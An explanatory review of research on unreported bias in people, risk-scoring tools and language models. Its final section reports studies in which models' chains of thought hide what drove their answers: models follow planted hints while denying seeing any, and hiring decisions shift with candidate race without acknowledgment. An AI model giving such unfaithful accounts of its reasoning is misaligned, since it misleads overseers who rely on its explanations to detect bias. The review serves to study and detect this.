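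Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, collected results like this and added experiments of their own. In one, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon", which was meant to make them answer "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of the intended answers from 10% to 20%. The students almost never gave the word pairs as a reason, though nearly all could still recall them. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

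When the researchers asked directly, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably influenced them. To check these answers, Nisbett and Wilson compared the number of people who reported an influence with an estimate of how many the cue had really influenced:

$$\text{awareness ratio} = \frac{\text{people reporting an influence}}{\text{target answers with the cue} - \text{target answers without it}}$$

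If people report accurately, the ratio of people who claimed an influence to people the cue had probably affected should be about 100%. It ranged from 0 to 244%, so for some words nobody reported a real influence, and for others far more people claimed one than had probably been affected.

In another study, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when asked.

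People also reported being influenced by things that had no effect. Students read an episode from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions included a passage about the baby's messy crib. The passage did not detectably change the emotional impact readers reported, but 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their decisions by judging which causes would be plausible, not by remembering how they decided. Their explanations are therefore right when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. The main evidence resembles the test for privileged access in language models. Students who had not read the crib passage predicted almost the same effect that its readers reported. In other experiments, outsiders given only a description of the situation also made much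 the same mistakes as the participants. If participants were using private knowledge of their own decisions, it did not make their answers more accurate.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged some weaknesses in this evidence. They had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions of which influences would work were no more accurate than the participants'. Some passers-by may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The students' reasons may also have been true more often than the group results suggest. If 20 of 100 people who learned a word pair say "Tide", about 10 of them would have said it anyway, and "my mother uses Tide" may be their real reason, but there is no way to tell from the experiment which 10 they are.

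Other psychologists objected that Nisbett and Wilson had not defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that some of the statistical tests were inappropriate. A reanalysis of Nisbett and Bellows's related experiment found clear evidence that participants had some access to their reasons.

### Choice blindness

To catch an individual giving a false explanation, an experimenter has to know that the explanation cannot be true. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) created such cases in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

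Participants immediately noticed only 46 of 354 swaps, or 13%. Counting everything they said afterwards, including doubtful claims, they detected at most 26%. They missed swaps between dissimilar faces about as often as swaps between similar ones. The researchers call this failure choice blindness. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents choice blindness as a way to restart the research Nisbett and Wilson had begun, which nobody was continuing despite the fame of their article.

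Independent raters found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between explanations for swapped faces and those for real choices. Some participants cited features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. These explanations cannot describe the original choice, even if they were sincere. Other participants mentioned features of the face they had chosen, so they had kept some trace of their original reasons.

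The two kinds of explanation sound alike, so people may also invent their reasons for genuine choices. Johansson and colleagues raise this possibility but do not claim to have shown it. Someone could have a true reason for a choice and still make one up when a trusted experimenter hands them the wrong picture. The choice also had few consequences, and the researchers had no doubt that most people would have noticed the swaps if asked to look for them.

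The effect extends beyond faces. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* summarises later experiments in which many participants missed such manipulations even when researchers accounted for attention, engagement and social effects. People also overestimate their ability to notice. In the face experiment, 84% of the participants who had detected nothing believed that they would have noticed such a swap.

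### When people do know their reasons

The strongest recent evidence on the other side comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), which reports five studies with a total of 1,144 participants. In three of them, people made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch. Each option had nine attributes, such as size or nearby traffic. Participants then reported how heavily they had weighed each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices.

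Individuals' correlations averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* reports that earlier studies comparing stated weights with weights revealed in choices typically found correlations between 0.40 and 0.70. Morris and colleagues argue that research from the 1970s and 1980s underestimated people's self-knowledge because it assumed that everyone adds up weighted attributes. Only 40% of their own participants did so, and the rest used shortcuts, such as considering a single attribute. People described their shortcuts much less accurately than their weights.

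Plunkett and colleagues tested fine-tuned language models with a similar design. Before any training in self-report, the models' stated weights correlated at about 0.5 with the weights they applied. The human results look better, but the two are only roughly comparable. About half the participants in the studies of homes had used only one attribute, so they only had to name it. Without those participants, the average correlations were 0.75 and 0.82.

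Morris and colleagues also showed each person's choices to an outside observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The people who had made the choices described them more accurately than the observers did. This is evidence against Nisbett and Wilson's strongest claim, that even correct reports do not come from introspection. But the attributes were on display and were respectable reasons for choosing a home, and Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be accurate in such cases. The results provide little evidence about influences that people would not think to list, such as whether a home appears on the left or the right.

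### Seeing bias in others

People who cannot detect bias in a particular decision might still admit to being biased in general. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) gave 24 Stanford students descriptions of eight common biases, such as taking credit for success and blaming failure on circumstances. On a nine-point scale, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 on average and that of the average American at 6.75. A second group rated themselves less biased than their classmates, but by a smaller margin.

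In another study, 79 of 91 students rated themselves as better than the average student at their university. They then read that 70–80% of people do this, and the researchers asked how an objective measure would rate them. Only 19 of the 79 said it would rate them less favourably than they had rated themselves. Most insisted their ratings were accurate, and some thought they had been too modest. Any one of them might have been right, but it is unlikely nearly all were.

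Pronin and colleagues also had people judge the same bias in themselves and in someone else. They gave pairs of students a bogus test of social intelligence, then told one student in each pair, chosen at random, that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the successful student thought the test was more valid than the unsuccessful one did. Students in these pairs thought the score had influenced their partner's opinion more than their own (4.30 versus 3.57 on a seven-point scale). Most of this difference came from successful students judging partners who had done badly. A second question about bias showed no significant difference.

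These studies were small, but *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings* (Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues, 2021) replicated the basic effect in preregistered experiments with 969 people. Participants rated themselves as less biased than others by about one standard deviation, a large gap. Pronin and colleagues had also found that people do not claim to be better than others at avoiding obvious failings such as procrastination, which suggested that the blind spot appears only for biases people cannot see themselves committing. This secondary result did not replicate in the larger samples, where participants also claimed fewer of these failings than they attributed to others, though the gap was still wider for biases.

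Pronin and colleagues attribute the blind spot partly to a lack of awareness. People who look inward for signs of bias may find none and conclude they are objective, while they judge others by their behaviour. Vanity probably contributes too. Chandrashekar and colleagues cite a finding that doctors think gifts from drug companies affect their colleagues' judgement but not their own. Asking those doctors about themselves would therefore be a poor way to find out whether the gifts influence them.

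### The dispute over implicit bias

The Implicit Association Test was supposed to avoid this problem by measuring reaction times instead of asking for opinions. In a common version, people press keys to sort faces and words as fast as they can. If someone is faster when white faces share a key with pleasant words than when Black faces do, the test records an implicit preference for white people. Scores often agree poorly with answers to direct questions, and many psychologists took this to mean that the preferences were unconscious.

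In 2014, Adam Hahn and colleagues tested this assumption by asking people to predict their own scores for five social groups. The predictions were surprisingly accurate, even though the scores agreed poorly with the attitudes people stated. One of the four studies suggested that people had some insight into their own responses, beyond a general idea of how others would score. Someone who reports no prejudice in a questionnaire may therefore be aware of a reaction that they reject or prefer not to mention. In that case, the person has a trace of the bias to report but is not disposed to report it.

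However, the scores may be poor predictors of behaviour. A 2009 review by Anthony Greenwald and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.24 between race scores and behaviour, and a 2013 review led by Frederick Oswald found one of about 0.15. These figures correspond to about 6% and 2% of the variation in behaviour. Defenders of the test reply that small effects add up over millions of decisions. But in 2019, Patrick Forscher and colleagues reviewed 492 studies that had tried to change implicit measures and found little sign that changing the scores changed behaviour. A person who correctly predicts their score may still not know whether the preference has ever affected a decision.

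### Matched job applications

A sincere, fluent explanation is weak evidence of what caused a decision, so economists who study hiring discrimination compare employers' decisions instead of relying on their explanations. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with almost 5,000 invented applications. They assigned the names at random, so applicants called Emily or Greg had the same qualifications on average as those called Lakisha or Jamal.

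Applications with distinctively white names received callbacks 9.7% of the time, compared with 6.5% for those with distinctively Black names. Employers who described themselves in their job ads as an "Equal Opportunity Employer" discriminated as much as other employers.

Because the names were assigned at random, the experiment shows that they caused the difference, but not what employers inferred from them. Some employers may have read the name as a sign of social class as well as race. The experiment also doesn't show who would have been hired after an interview, and it provides little evidence about any single employer, because most advertisements drew no reply to any of the applications.

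Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters dealt with this last problem by sending far more applications to each company. Their 2022 study used more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American employers, or about 770 per company. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. Nearly half of the lost replies came from the fifth of companies with the largest gaps. The researchers identified 23 companies that discriminated against Black applicants, using a method that limits the expected share of companies wrongly identified to 5%.

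The average gap between men and women was not significant, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. An overall average can hide biases in opposite directions. The same design works for language models, as in the paired loan applications that Arcuschin and colleagues used. One advantage is that the same model can judge both versions in separate conversations, so neither conversation reveals the comparison.

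### Noise in professional judgement

Professionals often disagree about identical cases, so comparing two decisions is not enough to establish bias. In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this unwanted variation "noise". They describe an insurance company that had several underwriters set premiums for the same cases. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%. The median difference was 55%, equivalent to one underwriter setting a premium of $9,500 and another $16,700.

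If the right premium is $13,100, the first underwriter is $3,600 too low and the second $3,600 too high. Their average is exactly right, but both customers get a bad price. In general, for judgements $x_1, \dots, x_n$ of a case with the correct value $t$ and an average judgement of $\bar{x}$,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - t)^2 = (\bar{x} - t)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2$$

The first term on the right is the squared average error, and the second is noise. In the insurance example, the first is zero and noise accounts for all the error. The noise term does not depend on $t$, so a company can measure it without knowing the right answer by giving the same case to several people.

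Judges disagree in the same way. In a 1981 study, 208 American federal judges read descriptions of 16 hypothetical cases, and in only three did they all agree on whether to imprison the offender. Short written descriptions leave out much that judges learn in court, so disagreement about real cases may be larger or smaller. One professional's judgments can also vary from day to day. When software developers estimated on two days how long the same task would take, their estimates differed by 71% on average, according to a 2016 article by Kahneman and colleagues.

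An underwriter might give a sensible explanation for a premium of $16,700, and a reader couldn't tell from it that a colleague would have asked for $9,500. This kind of variation, called noise, also affects people who review machine output. Because of noise, different decisions on two matched applications may have nothing to do with the applicants' names, so detecting bias requires finding a consistent shift over many cases.

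### Judges before and after meals

A consistent shift can still have a cause other than bias if the cases differ. In 2011, Shai Danziger and colleagues reported on 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, most of them on requests for parole. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after a food break. Many people took this as proof that hungry or tired judges deny parole, a bias that judges would be unlikely to give as a reason for their rulings.

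Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied that the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session and were less likely to succeed. Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern remained when they accounted for legal representation. In 2016, Andreas Glöckner pointed out that favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break will make fewer of them at the end of a session. His simulations suggested that this could explain part of the drop, though not necessarily all of it.

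Hunger may have had some effect, but researchers cannot separate it from the effect of case scheduling using the court records. Bertrand and Mullainathan's evidence is stronger because they assigned the names at random, so applications with different names were equally good on average.

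## Records of statistical tools: bias that accuracy figures hide

Court records could not settle why judges ruled as they did, partly because nobody can bring the same prisoner before the same judge twice. A statistical tool normally gives the same case the same score every time, and its owner can store the score and compare it with what happened later. Hospitals, courts and police forces use such tools to predict illness or new arrests. This comparison can reveal a lot about a tool's errors, but only its errors in predicting what somebody recorded. If the recorded outcomes are biased, the scores will be too, but the usual accuracy figures will still look good.

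### When the label is not the target

Developers train a tool to predict a label, the outcome recorded for each past case. The label often stands in for something harder to measure. Label bias is a gap between the label and what it stands in for that differs from group to group.

A hypothetical insurer wants to find its sickest members, so it trains a tool to predict each member's medical costs. Members of group A cost $1,000 a year per chronic illness. Members of group B find it harder to see a doctor and cost only $800 per illness. A tool that predicts costs perfectly gives a score of $4,000 to members of group A with four illnesses and to members of group B with five. If the insurer offers extra care to everyone who scores at least $4,000, people in group B have to be sicker to get it.

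More generally, let $H$ be a person's need, $Y$ the label and $R$ the score, and let each unit of need in group $g$ add $k_g$ to the label on average. If the score is calibrated to the label in both groups, and $k_g$ is the same at every score, then

$$E[Y \mid R=r, g] = r \quad\Rightarrow\quad E[H \mid R=r, g] = \frac{r}{k_g}$$

At any score, average need in group B is $k_A/k_B$ times that in group A, or 1.25 times in the example. An insurer with only costs on file cannot detect this, because both the costs and the tool's scores would be the same if each illness in group B also cost $1,000 but the group had fewer illnesses.

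Hiding group membership from the tool may not help. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) analyses a label that equals the true value plus an amount $B$ that depends only on the applicant's gender. It compares a tool's scores for male-presenting and female-presenting versions of the same application. The average difference works out as

$$\text{bias} = \text{bias}_{true} + (\bar{B}_m - \bar{B}_f)\,(\pi_m - \pi_f)$$

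Here $\text{bias}_{true}$ is the difference, not necessarily zero, that the tool would show if it had learned from true values. $\bar{B}_m$ and $\bar{B}_f$ are the average amounts added for men and women, and $\pi_m$ and $\pi_f$ are the average probabilities that an applicant with each version's features is a man. If past raters gave men 10 points too many and these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the tool inherits 6 of the 10 points. The inherited part disappears only when the application gives no clue to gender.

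A health-care scheduling tool is an example of how such clues can work. *The Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, a review by the American health-policy organisation KFF, describes a study in which the tool's schedules made Black patients wait 33% longer than others. The tool used employment status, postcode, type of insurance and past missed appointments, all of which are correlated with race.

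### Health cost and health need

The insurer in the example closely resembles a real case. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a commercial tool that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses. Its developer had trained it to predict medical costs and excluded race from its inputs. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

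The researchers had scores, costs and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The tool was close to unbiased when judged by costs. At the median score, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

The medical records, however, showed that at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than white patients with the same score. These measurements matter because a count of illnesses can miss undiagnosed ones in people who see doctors less often.

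Costs hid the difference because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including obstacles to getting care, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Whichever reasons apply, a tool that predicted cost accurately had to underestimate Black patients' needs.

To see how much depended on the label, the researchers trained three new tools on the same kind of data, changing only the outcome each one predicted. They then looked at the patients each tool placed in the top 3%:

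| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three predicted one another's outcomes reasonably well, so a developer could have defended any of them as accurate. But the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first to the last.

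The study's best-known figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally healthy at the margin. This raised the share of Black patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a tool can only predict imperfectly, so the 26.7% in the table is probably a better guide to what a different label would achieve.

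The developer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It calculated that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758, with the same inputs and training process. This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the bias.

### The COMPAS dispute

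In the health-cost study, the researchers could replace the label with a better one. A dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, began with a disagreement about which errors to count. In 2016, the American news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked who had a new arrest within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts scores of 5 or more out of 10 as higher risk and gives these results:

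| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher-risk rating. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased. General accuracy figures did not show this difference. On a standard measure of how well the scores ranked people by risk, ProPublica got 62.3% for Black defendants and 62.5% for white defendants.

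Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied by citing the figures in the last row. A higher-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for either group, which is what a judge reading the rating needs to know. Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel reanalysed the data and found no evidence of predictive bias by race. ProPublica answered that the situation looks very different to a defendant wrongly classed as a future criminal.

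*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that a mistake in building the two-year dataset raised its overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake affects the last row of the table but has little effect on the two error rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

### Why equal precision means unequal errors

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides could be right about the numbers. Let $p$ be the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. The positive predictive value (PPV) is another name for precision, and the true-positive rate (TPR) is another name for recall. Rearranging the formula for precision gives the false-positive rate:

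$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times \text{TPR}$$

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, their false-positive rates have to differ. With both set to 0.6, two groups of 1,000 people might look like this:

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
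| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False-positive rate | 0.40 | 0.17 |

The developer could lower the first group's false-positive rate to 0.17 while keeping its precision at 0.6, but recall in that group would fall from 0.6 to 0.26, so the tool would miss about three-quarters of the group's reoffenders. Raising the second group's false-positive rate to 0.40 at the same precision would require a recall of 1.4, which is impossible because recall cannot exceed 1.

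The conflict disappears if the groups have equal base rates, or if every flag is correct, which makes the false-positive rate zero in both groups. Neither was true in Broward County. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a similar result for the scores themselves. Except in special cases, if a score is calibrated in both groups, the average score among reoffenders, among everyone else, or both must differ between the groups.

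The formula weakens ProPublica's case in one respect. Unequal false-positive rates would appear even if a tool estimated everyone's risk as well as the data allowed, so they don't establish that it treats similar people differently. But they can still harm people. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives everyone flagged as high risk the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. The average penalties of two groups then differ by the difference in their flagging rates times the gap between the maximum and minimum. With ProPublica's figures and a gap of 10 months, among defendants who would not be arrested again, Black defendants would serve about two months longer on average than white defendants.

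Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, so the statistics cannot settle whether equal precision or equal error rates matter more.

### Arrests and offences

Both sides in the COMPAS dispute used arrests as the label. Suppose 40% of people in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence, and police arrest 90% of offenders in one and 60% in the other. The recorded rates are 36% and 24%. A tool calibrated to arrests will rate the first neighbourhood as riskier, and its precision may look equal in both. Some of its apparent false positives in the second neighbourhood will be people who did offend. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) therefore treats arrest records as a source of bias both in risk tools and in their evaluation.

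Adding more inputs can make this worse. Suppose two people each have three past arrests, but one lives where the police catch a larger share of offences. That person has probably committed fewer offences but is more likely to be arrested for any new one. Among people with the same number of past arrests, living in that neighbourhood therefore predicts less offending but more future arrests. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) explains that it is better to leave out an input if, once the other inputs are taken into account, it is related in opposite directions to the label (here, arrests) and the target (offending).

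*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) tested this by training one model on age and past arrests and another that also used neighbourhood. There is no reliable record of who really offended, comparable to the blood tests in the health-cost study, so the researchers generated offences from an assumed model of crime and policing. Under some of their assumptions, the model without neighbourhood predicted offending better, but the real relationship between policing and offending might be different.

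### People compared with formulas

A tool's biases matter less if the people it replaces do worse. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined studies that compared experts' predictions about health and behaviour with predictions from a formula. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they did substantially better than the experts in 33–47% of studies and substantially worse in 6–16%. Experts did relatively worse when they had interview data.

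Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues found that none of the earlier systematic reviews on predicting offending had directly compared risk tools with unstructured judgement, and that 89% of the underlying studies had serious flaws. Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues later analysed direct comparisons from 31 studies, covering 45,673 judgements, in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (2025). The tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending better than unstructured judgement, even after the researchers allowed for weaknesses in the studies.

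A particular statistical tool can be poor even if such tools outperform experts on average. Ryland, Burghart and colleagues (2025), in *Risk assessment tools used at the policing stage*, reviewed tools that police use to predict outcomes such as repeat violence by a partner. They concluded that the evidence does not support routine use of most of them, although some newer, larger ones performed better. The comparisons between tools and experts measure accuracy against recorded outcomes. If the records are biased, a tool may beat an expert partly by predicting the bias better.

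Bail decisions add another difficulty, because when a judge keeps someone in jail, nobody learns what that person would have done if released. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes this as the selective labels problem.

Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them commit a new crime. A tool would also release 70, but the judge released only 60 of those, 9 of whom committed a new crime. The other 10 stayed in jail, so the tool's total could be anything from 9 to 19, and the records don't show whether it would have done better than the judge. It is risky to assume that the 10 would have behaved like released defendants with similar files, since the judge may have jailed them because of something the files leave out.

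Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) faced this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* when they compared a learned tool with real judges. In general, researchers can narrow the uncertainty where cases reach judges more or less at random, because lenient judges release some of the people whom strict ones would jail. A judge may also care about more than the outcome a tool predicts, such as preventing violent crime in particular, so a better prediction does not necessarily lead to a better decision.

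Kleinberg and colleagues also trained an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. The results suggested that judges treat irrelevant variation as informative. Mullainathan, a co-author of the bail study, says that judges release many high-risk defendants while jailing low-risk ones.

Judges' decisions also differ by the defendant's race. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang report in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* that Black defendants in their data were 3.6 percentage points more likely than white defendants to receive monetary bail. As with COMPAS, the gap alone does not show how much is due to bias and how much to differences between the cases.

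The doctors in the health-cost study reviewed the tool's scores but hardly corrected its bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who entered the programme. Choosing patients at random within each score band would have given 18.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients predicted to have the most illnesses within each band would have given 26.9%.

### Is an algorithm's bias easier to find?

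Some economists argue that a biased algorithm has an advantage over a biased person because researchers can examine it more thoroughly. They can run it on any number of cases, and it won't get tired or give a self-serving explanation. They can inspect its training data and label, which are stored in files. They can also look for the cause of a bias by changing one part and retraining the algorithm, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with the label, whereas they can't retrain a doctor from the same starting point.

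The health-cost study supports this argument, but its researchers had unusual access to the tool's inputs, scores and objective, along with patients' later costs and illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that most large-scale algorithms are proprietary, so outsiders can often document a disparity but can only guess at its cause.

COMPAS is closer to the usual situation. ProPublica found the unequal error rates without the code, using scores from a public records request and arrests from court records. It could not determine what produced the scores. ProPublica reported in its original article that Northpointe had described the basics of its formula but kept the calculations secret. Outsiders later disagreed with the company even about the number of inputs. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, the company, by then renamed Equivant, complained that a published study had assumed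 137 inputs, when the risk score uses six.

Discovering the label bias in the health tool required a second measure of health and a record of each patient's race. Publishing the code would not have been enough to reveal it. A reader would have seen that the tool predicted costs and did not use race, and might have found both reassuring.

Many organisations do not record race, so auditors sometimes estimate it from other information. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) shows that this usually shrinks the measured gap between groups. Suppose a lender approves 80% of majority applicants and 60% of minority applicants, but 30% of the people an auditor classes as minority are really from the majority, and 5% of those classed as majority are really from the minority. If misclassified people are approved at the same rate as the rest of their real group, the auditor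 will measure approval rates of 79% for the majority and 66% for the minority, a gap of 13 points instead of 20. When classification errors are related to income or place of residence, they can also make discrimination appear where there is none.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) proposes a test for label bias that doesn't require a better label. The test checks whether a model separates positive from negative cases less well in the disadvantaged group, as it might if many labels in that group were wrong. It would miss the insurer's mistake, because a uniform 20% discount on group B's costs leaves its members in the same order, so the model would separate high costs from low ones equally well in both groups.

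*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) found a similar limit in tools that outline regions of an image. Its audit, which looks for disagreement between a model's predictions and the labels, could identify the affected group and the direction of the label errors while those errors still stood out from the rest of the image data. The audit became less sensitive once the model had learned the errors. The researchers recommend treating its results as signs of possible label bias, not as estimates of how many labels are wrong, and note that a small set of clean labels can confirm the bias directly.

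## Paired-input tests: biases that language models do not mention

Obermeyer and colleagues needed medical records to find the bias in the health-cost tool because a risk score comes without reasons. Language models usually give reasons for a decision, and those reasons might mention any bias. To check whether they do, researchers add a step to the paired-input test. When changing a detail changes the decision, they look for that detail in the model's chain of thought. If it is missing, they call the chain of thought unfaithful, meaning that it does not reflect how the model reached its answer.

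### Planted hints

This kind of test goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which Miles Turpin and colleagues published in 2023. They added text to a question to suggest a particular answer. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), the added text shifted the models' answers significantly, but their reasoning did not mention it. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes the results as a sign that chains of thought often misstate why a model gave its answer.

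Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, acknowledge such influences more often than other models but are still unreliable. Arcuschin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by James Chua and Owain Evans that used cues such as a line saying that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. Reasoning models acknowledged the cue's influence in 59% of cases, compared with 7% for other models. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* reports other tests in which reasoning models used a hint while writing "I don't see any hints in this question".

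Many reasoning models produce a long "thinking" passage and a shorter answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 open reasoning models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, and examined the 10,506 cases in which a model chose the hinted answer over the right one. In 11.8% of these cases, the model mentioned the hint in neither text, and in more than half, the answer did not mention it. Step-3.5-Flash mentioned the hint only in its thinking in 94.7% of cases, compared with 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. *Lie to Me* (2026) found a similar gap in GPT-OSS-120B, which acknowledged hints in 93% of its thinking passages and in none of its answers.

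In some of Young's cases, the model may have been going to choose the same wrong answer without a hint, so it had nothing to acknowledge. The leading commercial models of 2026 are also hard to compare. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, and that Anthropic and OpenAI publish some but measure and report faithfulness differently.

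### Realistic job applications

The name on a job application is a less obvious influence than a planted hint, which a model can easily quote. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had models screen real résumés under different names, much as economists have tested human employers. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

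The models showed almost no bias when given little more than a résumé. Gaps appeared when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Mistral Small 24B's gap in interview rates, which favoured Black candidates, grew from 2 to 11 percentage points. Across models and settings, gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Asking three commercial models to reason before deciding removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

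Karvonen and Marks used keyword searches and a second model to look for any mention of race or gender in the biased commercial models' reasoning, and found none. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed. Its reasoning never acknowledged either one. With only 63 cases, the true rate of acknowledgment could still be as high as about 5%.

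In a further experiment, the researchers edited the hidden states of open models. They found the average direction in which those states differ between prompts about Black and white people, and another for men and women. They then moved every hidden state to the midpoint along each direction. This cut the gaps to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a historically Black college's alumni group. These models therefore held information about the candidate's race, and that information affected their decisions.

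### An automated search

Karvonen and Marks decided in advance to test race and gender. Arcuschin and colleagues built a pipeline that proposes the factors to test, and applied it to hiring, loans and university admissions. The hiring task used 1,336 pairs, each made up of a real résumé and a job description. The loan task used 2,500 synthetic applications, and the admissions task used 1,500.

The pipeline first sorts a task's cases into ten groups by similarity. Without seeing the tested model's decisions, OpenAI's o3 model reads three cases from each group and proposes factors that might sway a biased evaluator. For each factor, o3 writes one instruction to make it more prominent and another to make it less prominent. GPT-4.1-mini then follows these instructions to produce two versions of each case it edits.

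An edit can easily change more than the factor being tested. When GPT-4.1-mini shortened résumés to test for a bias towards long ones, it also removed the applicants' achievements. A third model, GPT-5.2, therefore rates up to 100 pairs per factor on a five-point scale, and the pipeline keeps a factor only if at least 75% of those pairs score 4 or 5. This check removed 42% of the candidate factors, including résumé length.

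The tested model then decides the original cases. If its reasoning cites a factor in more than 30% of them, the pipeline drops that factor, since the model already mentions it. For the remaining factors, the model decides both versions of each case, starting with 200 pairs and doubling the number at each stage. GPT-5-mini reads the reasoning for every pair where the two decisions differ. If the reasoning cites the factor as a reason in more than 30% of these pairs, the pipeline drops that factor too.

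Some decisions would flip even if the edit were irrelevant, because the models choose their words partly at random. But an irrelevant edit should produce about as many flips in one direction as in the other. McNemar's test measures how far the flips depart from an even split. Suppose that in 2,500 pairs of loan applications, a model approves only the first version in $b = 150$ pairs and only the second in $c = 60$. The first version's approval rate is higher by $(150-60)/2{,}500$, or 3.6 percentage points. The test statistic is

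$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{90^2}{210} = 38.6$$

If the edit made no difference, a value this large would occur less than once in a billion tests. A noisier model might change its answer in one direction on 600 pairs and in the other on 510. The shift would still be 3.6 points, but the statistic would be only 7.3.

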